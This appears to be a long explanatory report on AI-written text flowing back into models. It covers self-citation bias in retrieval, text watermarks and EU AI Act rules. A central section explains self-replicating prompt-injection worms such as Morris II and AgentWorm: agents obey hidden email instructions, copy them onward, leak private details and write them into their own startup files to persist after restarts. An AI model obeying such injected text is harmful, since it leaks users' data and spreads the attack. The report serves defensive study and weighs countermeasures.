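The first two features are 1 if they apply to a page and 0 if they do not, and human-written pages are the baseline. The estimate for b₁ was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.29), so the citation rate was 26 percentage points higher for self-authored pages than for human-written pages with the same quality scores. The estimate for b₂ was close to zero. Without the quality scores, the gap between self-authored and human-written pages was 31.5 points, so the scores account for only about a sixth of it.

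This rules out the measured qualities as the main explanation, but the pages also differ in how much they cover. The model wrote its article from an answer that already combined information from all the original references, so the article can support much of the next answer, while each original page supports only part of it. A person writing from the same sources might also cite a good overview more often than the pages it summarizes. The scores rate each page separately, so they would only partly capture this advantage.

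Druck and Smith conclude that the results suggest self-bias, but they can't say whether it comes from the article's style or its content, because an article written from the model's own answer has both the model's phrasing and its choice of streamers. They propose adding an article in the model's style that gives a different answer, and testing whether one model also over-cites articles written by another. They had done neither when they published the study.

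### Do models favour their own text?

The idea of self-bias comes largely from tests in which models act as judges. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models and people, and self-recognition as its ability to tell its own outputs from theirs. The paper distinguishes the two because a model can favour a text without identifying it as its own.

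Researchers showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries and asked each model which was better, or which it had written. All three tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained versions of the models to recognise their own summaries, and trained others on unrelated tasks for comparison. Versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also tended to prefer them more strongly.

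Swapping the labels on the summaries also reversed both GPT models' preference on one of two news collections, but made no clear difference on the other. The results suggest a causal link, though Panickssery and colleagues say the correlation does not prove one. Reversing the order of the two summaries also changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

Later studies have weakened the general claim. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that a model competing with a much weaker one may be correct to choose its own output every time. The review in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that only about half of the earlier cases survived that study's stricter test. It also covers *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), which found that strong models' preference for their own answers to checkable questions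 was mostly justified because the answers were right. In another study in the review, eight of 20 judging models favoured their own text and nine favoured other models'.

Żatuchin also reanalysed an experiment in which five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five then chose between each of these descriptions and a human one. To separate a preference for a model's own text from a general liking for AI text, Żatuchin fitted

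y(i, j) = m + a(i) + b(j) + g × [i = j]

Here y(i, j) is the share of choices in which model j picks model i's text over the human text, and m is a constant. The term a(i) measures how much the models as a group favor model i's writing, and b(j) measures how much model j favors AI text in general. The bracket is 1 when a model judges its own writing and 0 otherwise, so g is the extra preference a model shows for its own text.

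The estimate of g was 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance, and the data make a value above about four points unlikely. The shared taste was much larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so this study too has a commercial interest behind it. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier.

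The premium of a few points in Żatuchin's data is much smaller than Druck and Smith's 26, but the tasks differ. Żatuchin's models chose between two descriptions of the same item. In Druck and Smith's simulations, the competing pages differed in content, and only the self-authored page came from the model's own answer to the exact question.

### Passages that answer the exact question

Experiments with retrieved passages suggest that this fit to the question matters. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answered questions from pairs of passages. When the models' passages were paraphrases of human ones, neither model showed a general preference for its own. But when GPT-3.5 could choose a passage written directly from the question and its correct answer, it did so 86% and 75% of the time on two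 sets of questions. Llama 2 did so 38% and 57% of the time. This follow-up used only 100 passages, but GPT-3.5's results show that a model can appear neutral in one test and strongly biased in another.

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested four models by giving each a passage it had written and a retrieved passage, only one of which led to the right answer. When the retrieved passage was the one that did, the models answered correctly at most 22% of the time, even though each had answered all of these questions correctly with the retrieved passage alone. The models also favoured passages by other models, though usually less strongly than their own.

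The team concluded that much of this bias arose because the generated passages resembled the questions more closely and were complete, whereas the retriever supplied extracts cut to a fixed length. When the team generated longer passages and cut them to the same length, the bias weakened. GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.75 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 means always following the generated passage and −1 means always following the retrieved one.

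GPT-3.5 tended to follow its own passage even when that passage disagreed with its stored knowledge. The team selected questions for which the model, without any passage, gave an answer that neither passage supported. On one set of these, it followed its own passage 68% of the time and the retrieved one 13% of the time. This doesn't settle the question for Druck and Smith's articles, because agreement there could also mean agreement with what the model would conclude from the other references. But it makes directness and completeness plausible causes alongside self-preference. Druck and Smith, too, found during development that dividing pages into smaller pieces for the retriever slowed the collapse.

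### Several models sharing one pool

Druck and Smith's simulations each involved a single model. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, had three small models, from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, share a collection of posts. It started with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, roughly balanced between positive, neutral and negative. At each step, every model read a random half of the collection and wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin, which then joined the collection. After t steps, the AI-written share was

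3t / (20 + 3t)

or 90% after 60 steps. Over those steps, a measure of the distance between the models' average answers fell from about 20 to about 5. Each model's own answers also became less varied.

The posts were chosen at random, so this convergence did not depend on a retriever that favoured AI text. But each model read ten posts at the start and about 100 at the end. Larger random samples from one collection resemble each other more, which would bring the answers closer together even if people had written all the posts. The experiment also used only one question. It supports the idea that different models can converge through a shared source, but doesn't replicate the finding that a single article is enough.

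### Which answers resisted and what they lost

Answers that were longer and named more items at the start were less likely to collapse. In the searched-pool simulations, later collapse had a correlation of −0.34 with the number of different items in the first round and −0.25 with the length of the answers. Both correlations are modest; the first accounts for about 12% of the variation, and some of that may reflect the requirement that every item on a list match.

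Items that appeared in few of the first answers usually dropped out, while only about 7% to 10% of those that appeared in all ten did. In the simulation about video games, all ten first-round answers included *Half-Life*, but none did by round ten. Items near the top of an answer survived more often than those further down.

Some agreement is desirable. Axios points out that people who ask who won a sports final or when a shop closes want the same correct answer every time. Druck and Smith excluded factual questions for this reason. In their simulations, however, agreement was a poor sign of consensus, since another run on the same question could produce agreement on different names.

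### Possible remedies

Druck and Smith discuss several remedies but tested none. A search system could filter out AI-written pages before the model sees them. The filter would have to be very accurate, because one article can be enough. Suppose 30 self-authored articles exist and a detector independently misses 1% of such pages. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

Epoch AI measured a miss rate of 8.8% for text imitating a particular author's style, and at that rate the chance is 94%. The filter would also remove many AI-written pages that had no special influence in the regression. A system could instead compare each page with the model's own answer, but the two may match because both are right.

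Filtering by authorship would also miss articles that people write around a model's answer. Such articles could contribute to what researchers call knowledge collapse, a wider loss of variety in what people know and write. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports a study in which chatbots exposed users to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search did.

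Search systems could also remove near-duplicates and favour varied results. This might help once many similar articles have accumulated, but the first article written from the model's own answers would have no duplicates. Favouring varied results would also require varied, relevant pages to exist, and could make weak sources more prominent on questions where the good ones agree.

Developers could instruct or train the model to include a wider range of answers, or to rely more on what it learned in training. The evidence on instructions is mixed. Early in the project, GPT-5.1 gave very short answers that collapsed quickly, so Druck and Smith changed the prompt to get longer ones, but they didn't try a prompt designed to prevent collapse. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) tested 13 interventions, including different prompts, sampling settings and mixtures of models,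 in groups of models that exchanged text for 200 to 1,000 rounds. None reliably restored variety of meaning. Those groups worked in a closed loop, whereas a search engine can bring in new pages.

Commercial systems may already use some of these measures. OpenAI told Axios that it was "constantly refining" its search indexing, ranking and model behaviour, and Anthropic said it was always improving its methods, but neither statement described a specific safeguard. A useful test would add human-written articles and articles written from the model's own answers to the pool at different rates, and measure how much human writing is needed to keep the answers varied.

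## Instructions that copy themselves through an email assistant

In Druck and Smith's simulations, articles returned to the model because the researchers put them back. A text can also cause its own return if it contains an instruction to copy it and a model obeys. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows instructions contained in a document or message. An email assistant is especially exposed because it puts messages from strangers in the same prompt as its user's request. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that retrieval adds to the risk, since the application inserts documents automatically and the model may treat them as trusted. OpenAI's ranking of roles gives quoted text no authority, but how well a model follows that ranking depends on its training.

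*Not what you've signed up for* (2023) had already tested the idea in a mock-up. An assistant read an email containing an instruction, looked up its user's contacts and sent the same instruction to three of them. This was easier than it would normally be because the mock-up put the email in a system message, which has the highest-ranked role.

### The Morris II loop

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) designed a self-copying message in ordinary English that spreads through stored email. They called it Morris II, after a 1988 worm that was one of the first programs to copy itself between computers across the internet.

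Suppose Ana's assistant stores all her mail in a searchable collection, including a hostile message from a stranger. A few days later, Ana asks for a draft reply to Ben. The retriever selects related emails as background, and the hostile message is among them. The model follows the instructions in it, copies the message into the draft and adds private details from the other emails. Ana sends the draft, Ben's assistant stores it, and the same thing can happen when Ben next writes to someone.

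The hostile text is a model's output from the first reply onward, and it reaches each new mailbox under a colleague's name. It can spread without anyone clicking a link, but a user may have to send the draft, and could notice the strange passage by reading it first. The harm is that Ana's correspondents see her private details. The attacker doesn't receive them, because the email program sets the recipient and the model writes only the text.

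### Twenty mailboxes and twenty hops

Cohen and colleagues used their own emails in the first version of the study. For the revised version, they took 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails are a standard research collection, and added the hostile message to each mailbox. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote 3,000 drafts. When the prompt included 20 retrieved emails, about one in five replies contained both an exact copy of the instructions and some private data. The rate was similar when the model expanded a user's draft and lower when it wrote an email from a subject line alone.

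This rate depends heavily on the size of the mailbox. Picking 20 emails at random from about 100 would include the hostile one 20% of the time, so random retrieval and almost perfect copying would produce roughly the same rate. Picking 20 at random from 10,000 would include it 0.2% of the time. Real retrieval can do better or worse than chance. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it found the hostile email between 19.5% and 77.1% of the time, depending on the harmless text at the start of that email.

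A second test left out retrieval and measured only how well the text survived. It used 50 random orderings of the 20 employees. The first employee's assistant wrote an email with the hostile message among its background material, the next assistant received that email, and so on for 20 hops. With ten emails in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the instructions and added private data close to 100% of the time throughout. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell to 64% by the twentieth hop. Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed above 90% until the eleventh hop and finished between 40% and 80%, depending on the number of emails in the prompt.

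### Why the text survives

If Gemini 1.5 Pro's losses were spread evenly, each hop would have preserved the text with probability

0.64^(1/20) ≈ 0.978

In the library story, each detail had about a 95% chance of surviving an early step. Morris II, by contrast, has to survive whole. If a passage had ten details, each with an independent 95% chance of surviving each step, all ten would survive one step 60% of the time and 20 steps about once in 28,000 attempts.

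The library chain lost details because the model had to decide what was important. A model that obeys the hostile message makes no such decision, and each copy contains the instruction to make the next one. Zeng's relays also preserved facts almost perfectly when the model was told to copy exactly, but the researcher had to supply that instruction at every step. A damaged copy of Morris II usually stops spreading, so the copies still in circulation tend to be intact.

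The advantage shrinks when a model rewords the text. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested self-copying instructions on OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's emails. In chains of up to five hops, instructions that the model had to write out again lasted an average of 3.0 hops. They became vaguer, and an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer. Instructions in a web page lasted 4.1 hops and those in an add-on package lasted 4.8, because the agents passed on the link or package and the wording stayed the same.

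### When one infection leads to more

Whether the text spreads depends on how many new mailboxes each infected one reaches:

R = n × r × c

Here n is the number of new people who receive an email from the infected assistant and use a similar assistant, r is the chance that the assistant retrieves the hostile message when it writes an email, and c is the chance that the model then copies it. If n is 30, r is 5% and c is 90%, R is 1.35. The number of new infections grows by 35% per round on average, so the tenth round adds about 20. If the mailbox grows and r falls to 3%, R is 0.81, and the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about five mailboxes, including the first. Even with R above one, an outbreak can end early by chance, and it slows once most recipients already have the message.

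In the Enron test, r × c was about 0.2, so an assistant would have to write to more than five new people for R to exceed one. The final version of the study, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reports that each infected assistant compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. At the rate in the Enron test, an assistant would have to write to 100 new people in that time to compromise 20, and all 100 would have to use vulnerable assistants.

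Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts per round and multiplied this by the attack's success rate. The result was 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant model, and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent also carried out a harmful command, but the instructions can spread without that. Kimi-K2.5 passed them on in 55% of trials, so 2.75 would be a better estimate for it under the same assumption. However, five contacts is a guess, and with one contact per round no model's estimate would exceed one. The team also expects slower spread in practice, because real channels are busier and people may notice odd requests.

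An average across several kinds of agent can hide a risk. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, works through an example with two kinds, neither of which could sustain an outbreak alone. Because they also infect each other, their combined reproduction number is 1.092. Isolating the agents and protecting their stored files reduces it to 0.381.

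### From test assistants to real products

The researchers ran the 2024 experiments on an assistant they had built. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants, using only their own accounts. Hostile text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents made the assistants delete events, start a video call and open the windows of a flat. The last of their 14 scenarios was a worm that would email itself to a victim's contacts, but they describe it only as something an attacker could build.

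They reported the problems to Google in February 2025. Google replied that it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software that detects injected instructions. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on Google's products. The paper's summary of Google's statement mentions extensive internal testing but includes no figures. The code and data that Cohen, Bitton and Nassi released for *Here Comes the AI Worm* also include a demonstration of the full loop on Gemini Workspace, the version of Gemini in Google's office software.

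Studies in 2026 turned to agents that can change their own files. In 63% of *AgentWorm*'s 2,250 trials with five models, the agent wrote the hostile instructions into the file it reads at the start of each session, carried them out after a restart and passed them on. In all 90 trials of a separate test, the instructions were still in the file after five restarts. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration that spread between programming assistants through shared code. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied ideas and goals that agents pass on by openly persuading each other. Agents also saved these ideas in files, so the ideas remained after the context window was cleared.

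OpenAI found the same weakness in its own models. On 25 September 2026, it disclosed that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, had produced self-copying instructions in simulated environments (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In the simplest case, a user asked for a reply to an email about a training session. The agent obeyed hidden text in the email, so it answered in Spanish and copied the hidden text into its reply. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the model in that case was based on GPT-5.4-mini. A longer attack through the messaging service Slack worked on GPT-5.5.

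OpenAI said it had seen no sign of such attacks in real incidents or anywhere else outside its training environments. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to early August 2026, describes Morris II as proof that the attack is feasible, not as an outbreak on public email. Hostile instructions do circulate in public. One study that Matsuoka cites checked 98,380 add-ons for agents and confirmed 157 as malicious, though it found no self-spreading outbreak. The lack of recorded cases is only moderately reassuring, because an instruction with a mild effect, such as a reply in the wrong language, could spread for some time before anyone investigated it.

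### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to write a rule into the agent's standing instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of rules that OpenClaw users had published. General advice to be careful reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding a rule that outside content is data and never an instruction reduced it to 53%. Rules that also protected the agent's own files reduced it to 37%. With five contacts per round, that still gives an R of 1.85. In *Mind Viruses*, by contrast, the ideas failed to spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about them. One reason for the difference may be that the *AgentWorm* instructions end up in the same file as the rules, where the model gives both equal weight.

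Training may teach models to separate data from instructions more reliably than a written rule does, since models differ widely in how often they obey injected text. In a US government test that Matsuoka cites, DeepSeek R1-0528 attempted the harmful action in 37% to 49% of cases, depending on the attack, while the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 setups averaged 3% to 4%. OpenAI now includes self-copying instructions in its training and expects future models to resist them better, but neither news report includes a measured improvement.

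A second approach limits what the agent can do even if it obeys a self-copying instruction. The table shows how often four models completed each stage of the *AgentWorm* attack.

| Protection | Stored the instructions | Carried them out | Passed them on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted system commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands prevented the immediate damage but barely slowed the spread. The sandbox, a sealed environment whose contents disappear after the session, prevented the agent from saving the instructions. It also discards useful changes that the agent makes to its own files, which is a drawback for an assistant meant to learn from experience. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations that the team could read had the sandbox switched on. One user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approval prompts and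 went back to an older version of the software.

For email, the equivalent limits are on what the assistant may read and send. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that access rules should depend on who is taking part in an exchange, because otherwise any document in a mailbox may enter the prompt. Requiring users to confirm before the assistant sends an email would also reduce n, if they read the drafts.

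The third approach checks the text itself. Cohen and colleagues built a detector that compares each draft with the emails in the prompt and warns the user if the draft closely copies one of them. With a threshold chosen to catch every hostile draft in their test, it wrongly flagged 1.5% of normal ones. At the default setting, it also caught every hostile draft but wrongly flagged 2.8% of normal ones. The final version wrongly flagged 1.7% and added at most 38 milliseconds per draft.

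A false-alarm rate of 1.5% is still high when attacks are rare. If one draft in 10,000 contained a hostile copy, users would see about 150 false warnings for each real one and might stop paying attention. The detector was also less accurate on Hillary Clinton's emails, and the team didn't test it against attackers trying to evade it. An attacker could have the model reword the text to disguise the copying, but the *AgentWorm* chains suggest that rewording would also weaken the instructions.

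This detector works after the model has written a draft. An assistant could instead check messages before it stores them, for example by keeping only mail from known senders. Cohen and colleagues discuss this option but don't measure it, and they note that the assistant would have less background. The filter would block the first message from a stranger, but if one assistant let that message through, later copies would come from coworkers and pass the check.

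## Watermarks in text that is rewritten, translated or retrieved

Most of the experiments so far needed a person or a model to judge meaning. Ghafouri and Ferrara chose which 26 details of the library story to count, and the *Broken Telephone* team had Claude check each claim against the original. Watermarks allow a cleaner test of what survives, because a watermark's pattern is known in advance and is separate from what the text says. Anyone with the secret key can use the same formula to measure the watermark's strength after each change.

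### The green-list method

Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the best-known methods in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. According to their follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), it works like this at every step:

1. The model gives each possible next token a score, as usual.
2. The software feeds the previous h tokens and a secret key into a random number generator.
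3. It uses the result to put a share γ of all tokens on a green list. The rest are red.
4. It adds a bonus δ to the score of every green token and then picks a token in the usual way.

The bonus multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. If a green word and a red word were equally likely, the bonus raises the green word's probability from 50% to 88%. But if the only sensible word is red and had a probability of 99.9%, the bonus raises the probability of the green alternatives from 0.1% to only 0.7%. Text that leaves few choices of word therefore carries a weak watermark.

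To check a text, a detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the green list at each position again, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens checked, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. The numerator is the excess of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of g in unmarked text.

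Suppose a text has 200 tokens, γ is 0.5 and 140 tokens are green. Then z is 40 / √50, or about 5.7. With a threshold of 4, an unmarked text would trigger a false alarm about once in 30,000 checks. If a rewrite halves the excess over the expected 100 green tokens, leaving 120, z falls to 2.8 and the detector fails to detect the watermark. An 800-token text with the same proportion of green tokens has 480 of them, and z is 5.7 again. In general, if a share s of the excess survives, the text must be 1/s² times as long to reach its original score.

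The warehouse manager's paragraph has 29 words, or roughly 40 tokens. If 70% of them were green, z would be only 2.5, so the detector would miss the watermark even in the unedited text.

Changing one token also damages the mark on the next h tokens, because the detector uses the changed token to work out their green lists. If someone changes a share c of the tokens, scattered at random, the share of positions that keep their mark is

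(1 − c)^(h + 1)

When a quarter of the tokens change, the share of tokens that survive along with the h tokens before them is 56% for h = 1 and 24% for h = 4. In the 200-token example, z would fall from 5.7 to 3.2 for h = 1 and to 1.3 for h = 4. Real edits often come in clusters, which leave longer stretches intact and so weaken the watermark less.

### The marks in current products

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When a sentence could continue with either "overcast" or "grey", a random number normally settles the choice. With the watermark, the key and the few preceding words determine that number. The method doesn't give a bonus to any group of words, as Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains. Google DeepMind tested it on some of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in users'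 ratings. Google now uses it to mark most of its AI-generated text, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.

OpenAI announced its own watermarking method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Rijo (2026) reports the company's test results in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. With a false-alarm target of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. After a quarter of the words had changed, the detector found the watermark only 17% of the time.

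The drop from 80% to 17% may exaggerate how much of the pattern disappears. Suppose both figures describe 200-token passages, and scores vary as much as they do in unmarked text. A 1% false-alarm rate then means a threshold of about 2.3. For 80% of passages to pass it, their average score must be about 3.2, and for 17% to pass, about 1.4. About 43% of the pattern would therefore have survived, and the detector would again find it 80% of the time in passages a little over five times as long. Real scores probably vary more than this, since the same assumptions predict a 98% detection rate for 400 tokens, while the reported rate is 95%.

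Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark and a complete rewrite to remove it, but gives no figures.

### Old marks and new ones

When a model rewrites a marked text, it may weaken the existing mark and add one of its own. The table shows both effects, assuming the rewriting model also uses a watermark. The entry for summaries follows from how the marks work, not from a measurement.

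| Change | Mark already in the text | Mark that the rewriting model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Stays | None |
| Proofreading | Mostly stays | Often too weak to detect |
| Changing a quarter of the words | OpenAI's detector finds it 17% of the time | Weak |
| Rewriting completely | Disappears | Strong |
| Summarising | Mostly disappears, because the wording is new | Strong, but hard to detect in a short summary |
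| Translating | Usually loses more than 80% of its strength | Strong |

The figure for translation comes from He and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* They had models write 200-token responses with three kinds of watermark and measured each mark's strength before translation (S) and after it (Ŝ). One of their measures, which *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking* (2024) also sets out, is the correlation between the two:

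r = cov(S, Ŝ) / (σ(S) σ(Ŝ))

The correlation was generally below 0.3, so a text with an unusually strong mark before translation often didn't have one afterwards. The other measure, the relative change in strength, was mostly above 80%. A loss of 80% would reduce the score in the 200-token example from 5.7 to 1.1, and the text would have to be 5,000 tokens long to score 5.7 again.

Watermarks did not survive translation into a similar language significantly better than translation into a distant one. Facts survived better in French than in Thai, but a watermark's pattern depends on the tokens, and even a perfect translation replaces nearly all of them. SIR, which is based on the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact words, was the most durable of the three marks, though it also weakened noticeably. Salem and colleagues report more generally that models can be made to carry hidden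 state in their outputs, and that signals in the meaning survive rewriting better than signals in the characters.

A watermark therefore best identifies the last model that chose most of the words. If Gemini had marked its text at every step of the library chains, the final version would carry mainly the mark from the last step, and at about 50 words it would probably be too short for a detector. The mark can also mislead people about who wrote the original. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text may carry Claude's mark because Claude translated or summarised it, even if the ideas came from someone else.

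Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised this problem for press releases that people draft and then ask Claude to clean up, format or translate. The concern is justified for translations, because Claude chooses every word. It is weaker for proofreading, because nearly all the words are still the writer's and the few corrections may not be detectable.

### Text that a model copies from its prompt

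Reingestion can also affect the mark that a model adds to new text. SynthID-Text treats the last few tokens as a context, and marks the choice of the next token only the first time a context occurs. Otherwise, the key would push a repeated phrase towards the same continuation every time. The published software starts with an empty list of contexts, so a context that has appeared only in the prompt still counts as new. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried a version that counts the prompt's contexts as already used.

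In the experiment, a small open model wrote out a number and the start of a sentence, then chose one of four fruits. Desyatirikov measured how much the probability of a particular fruit varied with the number's last digit, which a watermark should affect. When the model copied a 40-digit number from the prompt, the probability varied by 0.91 with the standard watermark and by 0.10 without one. It also varied by 0.10 with the altered version, so this measurement could no longer detect the watermark.

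In another test, the prompt showed the digits separated by spaces and the model had to write the number without them, which created a new context. With four-digit numbers, the probability then varied by 0.79 with either version of the watermark. It also varied by 0.36 with no watermark, so this comparison was less clear than the first.

If a product worked like the altered version, a model that lightly revised its own earlier text would add little new watermarking, since most of the contexts would already be in the prompt. Outsiders can't tell whether this applies to Claude, because Anthropic hasn't published the details. Desyatirikov's first ten tests of Claude Fable 5.1 found no watermark, although Anthropic states that the model has one. In a redesigned test, Fable's choices varied by 0.57, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models not yet watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of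 the requests, more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rule Desyatirikov had set in advance. When Anthropic later watermarked the other two models, one developed a shift of the same size without refusing any requests, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation.

### Marked documents behind a RAG answer

The software that picks the tokens holds the watermark key, so a model has no direct way to recognise its own watermark in a retrieved document. It may still reproduce some of the watermark's pattern in its answer. *Ward* (Jovanović et al., 2024) used this to test whether a RAG system had someone's documents in its collection. The owner watermarks the documents, asks the system questions that the documents could answer, and checks the answers for the watermark.

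The team tested GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B. In some tests, the system's instructions told the model not to repeat its sources word for word and to refuse questions about what was in its context. Ward still worked, and it was the only method that worked consistently in the harder of the two test settings.

Two of the team's choices help explain this. They set the bonus δ to 3.5, which raises a 50% chance of a green word to 97%. They also made the green list depend on only two preceding tokens, so a borrowed phrase of three tokens was enough to carry some of the pattern into the answer.

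Combining answers then makes a faint pattern measurable. Suppose each answer has 100 tokens and 53% of them are green, where chance would give 50%. One answer scores 0.6, which is no evidence. But 50 such answers contain 5,000 tokens, 2,650 of them green, and together score 4.2. The owner can therefore use the method to detect that a system uses the documents, but an ordinary reader can't use it to tell whether a single answer came from AI-written pages.

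### Detectors that need no watermark

Most AI-text detectors work without a watermark key. They look for features typical of AI writing, such as predictable wording or favourite phrases, so they can recognise text from many models. OpenAI withdrew one such detector in 2023 because it was not accurate enough, according to Information Age, but the best ones have improved a great deal since. In the tests by Graphite and Epoch AI, GPTZero missed at most 11% of AI text and wrongly flagged at most 1.4% of human text, whereas textGrain missed about 20% of even unedited 200-token passages.

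The comparison is rough because the tests used different texts, and Graphite's whole articles may have been longer than OpenAI's passages. For the green-list method, the false-alarm rate can be calculated from the threshold, whoever wrote the text. Raising the threshold from 2.3 to 4 cuts false alarms from 1% to about one in 30,000, but the detector then misses more marked text. Developers of a detector that relies on style instead have to measure the rate on human writing, and it may be higher for people who write differently from those in the sample.

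Style can survive a paraphrase that breaks a watermark. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) tested three research detectors on AI text before and after another model paraphrased it. The table gives their detection scores out of 100.

| Detector | News summaries | Stories | Encyclopedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 96.8 → 95.3 | 92.2 → 89.5 | 94.9 → 92.8 |
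| Lastde++ | 93.4 → 91.3 | 92.7 → 91.9 | 97.3 → 92.1 |
| SurpMark | 97.8 → 97.3 | 94.3 → 94.1 | 96.1 → 95.5 |

The largest loss was about five points. One reason may be that a model also wrote the paraphrases, so they still read like typical AI text even without the first model's words. However, the paraphrasing model was fairly simple, and a stronger one or a human editor might hide more. *DetectRL-X* (2026) extends such tests to many languages and includes translation into another language and back. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) trains a detector on paraphrased examples to make it more robust.

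A style detector is currently more practical than a watermark detector for a search system that filters pages before they reach a model, because it also works on text from models that have no watermark.

### What EU law requires

Companies are adding watermarks now largely because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that providers of AI systems must mark generated text in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, under an amending law that A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

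Organisations that use AI have a separate duty, also in force since 2 August, to visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance (a spell-check doesn't count) or if it is under editorial control.

The marking duty doesn't cover several of the ways text returns to a model. The European Commission exempts source code, standard editing, and output that passes automatically between machines without a person seeing it. This last exemption could cover some agents' summaries and stored notes. The Commission's final guidelines, published on 20 July 2026, also exempt AI translations, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) and Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. Providers don't have to mark text from before August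 2026, so retrievers will keep finding unmarked AI pages for years.

Anthropic watermarks text from its supported models worldwide, including translations, and had extended the watermark to many older models by December 2026. According to Rijo, OpenAI's plan covers eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and developers anywhere who use its models through the API can turn the watermark on.

A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, explains how to comply. According to the European Commission, it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accepted the code as adequate in July, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of that month. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

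The code requires providers to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Images and other files generally need two kinds of mark, but plain text needs only one because it can't carry metadata, the descriptive information that software attaches to a file. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) notes that the code also recommends preserving other systems' metadata when their output becomes input. This doesn't help with a paragraph pasted into a prompt, which has no metadata.

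Few people can check a text for these marks. The code restricts text-watermark detection to specialists because it is less reliable than other kinds. Anthropic offers its detector to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to some business customers. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations. For now, checking a page for every company's mark requires access to each company's detector. The code requires providers to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared detection service or a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector.
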